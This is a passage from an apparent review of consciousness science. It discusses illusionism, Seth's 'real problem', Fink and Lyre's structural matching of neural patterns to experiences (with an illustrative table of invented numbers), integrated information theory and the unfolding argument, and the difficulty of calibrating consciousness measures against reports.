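The usual objection to illusionism is that an illusion is itself an experience. If it seems to me that I am in pain, something already feels like pain. Illusionists answer that "seeming" here means only that the brain represents a state in a certain way and the person judges accordingly, with no further feeling involved. Their opponents reply that this leaves out the feeling itself, which is what needs explaining. Neither side can appeal to introspection without begging the question, because they disagree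 about whether introspection is reliable. Illusionism does have the practical advantage of giving neuroscientists a problem they know how to work on.

### Seth, Fink and Lyre: explaining what experiences are like

Anil Seth also thinks neuroscientists should choose a better problem, but he does not deny that experience has a feel. His "real problem", a term he has used since 2016, is to explain, predict and control the properties of experience in terms of what happens in the brain and body. He expects the hard problem to shrink as this work succeeds, and like Dennett he draws a comparison with vitalism. Biologists explained reproduction, metabolism and growth one by one until nobody felt the need for a life force.

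Seth's approach could explain a good deal about how we see faces, such as why we see a face as a whole rather than as a collection of features, why an upside-down face looks strange, and why people sometimes see faces in clouds. It might also show why a change in the fusiform gyrus alters the look of a face but not the sound of a voice. It would not directly explain why there is any experience. Chalmers responds to the comparison with vitalism by arguing that reproduction and growth are functions, so once biologists had explained those functions, there was nothing left to explain. It is hard to know in advance whether the same will be true of experience, but Seth's programme is worth pursuing either way.

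The philosophers Sascha Benjamin Fink and Holger Lyre give the idea a more exact form. They argue that an experience is the experience it is because of how it resembles and differs from others. Orange looks more like red than like green, and a proper neural correlate should preserve such relations. Suppose a volunteer rates how different three pictures look, and a scanner measures how different the corresponding patterns in the fusiform gyrus are. The numbers are invented:

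| Pair of pictures | Judged difference (0 to 10) | Difference between patterns (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's face and Beth's face | 2 | 0.2 |
| Anna's face and a house | 9 | 0.9 |
| Beth's face and a house | 9 | 0.9 |

The match between differences in fusiform patterns and differences in experience explains why this pattern goes with seeing Anna's face, given how the other patterns go with other experiences. This somewhat weakens Levine's complaint that any feeling would fit the firing of C-fibres equally well, because under most pairings of feelings with patterns, the differences between feelings would not match the differences between patterns.

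Not all of them would, however. If the patterns for Anna and Beth changed places, every number in the table would stay the same. Adding more faces would probably remove that symmetry, since real experiences differ from one another unevenly, but nobody has shown that it would remove every symmetry. Structure is also not enough for experience, since the left fusiform gyrus in the masking experiments distinguished between words that people did not consciously see. So a structural match could help explain why an experience is of Anna and not Beth, while leaving open why there is an experience at all.

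Forti doubts that neural structure will explain experience at all, because the two are too different to compare directly. He suggests looking for structure within experience first, beginning with simple features of vision such as the way an object stands out from its background. He concedes that appearance alone does not reveal a complete structure.

### Tononi: starting from experience

Supporters of IIT try to avoid the gap by starting from experience instead of the brain. Giulio Tononi and colleagues list five properties that they consider essential to every experience: it exists for the person who has it, has parts, is specific, is unified, and has definite limits. They then look for a physical counterpart of each property, and identify the experience with the structure of causes and effects that has all five counterparts.

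Proponents of integrated information theory would work out the cause-effect structure of the whole posterior hot zone rather than try to derive the look of a face from a fusiform response. They would expect the part of that structure that depends on fusiform cells to correspond to the face. If it did, the theory would explain both which experience occurs and why a response in an isolated piece of fusiform cortex is not enough.

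The theory's weak point is the step from experience to physics. Even if every experience is unified, it does not follow that a physical system with unified causes and effects has an experience. Supporters treat the step as a hypothesis that can explain other findings, which is a reasonable way to defend it. But this defense, much like Papineau's, only gives a reason to accept an identity because of what it explains. It does not prove that the mechanism must be conscious.

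IIT may also be hard to test. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige describe the "unfolding argument", which concerns networks whose signals loop back on themselves. In principle, one can replace such a network with a longer one that has no loops but produces the same output as the original for every input. The two would behave identically, including in what they report about experience, yet according to IIT the original could be conscious and the replacement could not. No experiment that relies on behaviour could detect the difference. Some supporters reply that behaviour should not be the only evidence, though this leaves open what other evidence there could be. Others reply that the argument depends on a hidden premise about brain states.

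### What reports cannot calibrate

McKilliam, in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, suggests setting aside the debate over whether science can remove the sense of mystery. He is more worried that researchers may be unable to decide between competing theories.

The main reason for worry is that every correlate depends on reports, even when an experiment does not ask for them. The eye movements that stand in for reports during binocular rivalry also depend on actual reports, as does the cut-off for the brain's response to a magnetic pulse. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige note that without any report, researchers do not know what the person experienced.

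Someone who has an experience but no access to it will not report it, and neither will someone who has no experience. Reports therefore cannot show that a brain area contributes nothing to phenomenal consciousness, unless one assumes that people can always access their experiences.

Scientists faced a similar circularity with temperature. They first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot or cold. Later, thermometers became reliable enough to correct those feelings, for example when the same water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one. Researchers may be able to do the same with consciousness by finding several measures that agree with one another and explain why some reports are wrong. But measures of consciousness that have all been tuned to reports could easily share a mistake, which is unlikely with different thermometers because they rely on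 different physical effects of heat.

Using a measure on someone who cannot report requires the further assumption that it is linked to experience in that person in the same way as in people who can. The assumption is fairly safe for a healthy adult who is dreaming, and less so for a patient with a severe brain injury. Some patients recover and describe what they went through, but this checks the assumption only for those who recover and remember.

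Levine described a version of this problem in 1983. Suppose that people feel pain when their C-fibres fire. We then meet creatures that behave exactly as if they were in pain, but they have a hydraulic nervous system in which "D-valves" open instead. Pain might be C-fibre firing alone, or it might be either C-fibre firing or D-valve opening. Both hypotheses fit every observation of human beings and everything the creatures do. Real cases are less extreme but raise the same problem. A newborn's brain, for example, differs from an adult's in many ways, and evidence from adults alone cannot show which of those differences matter to experience.
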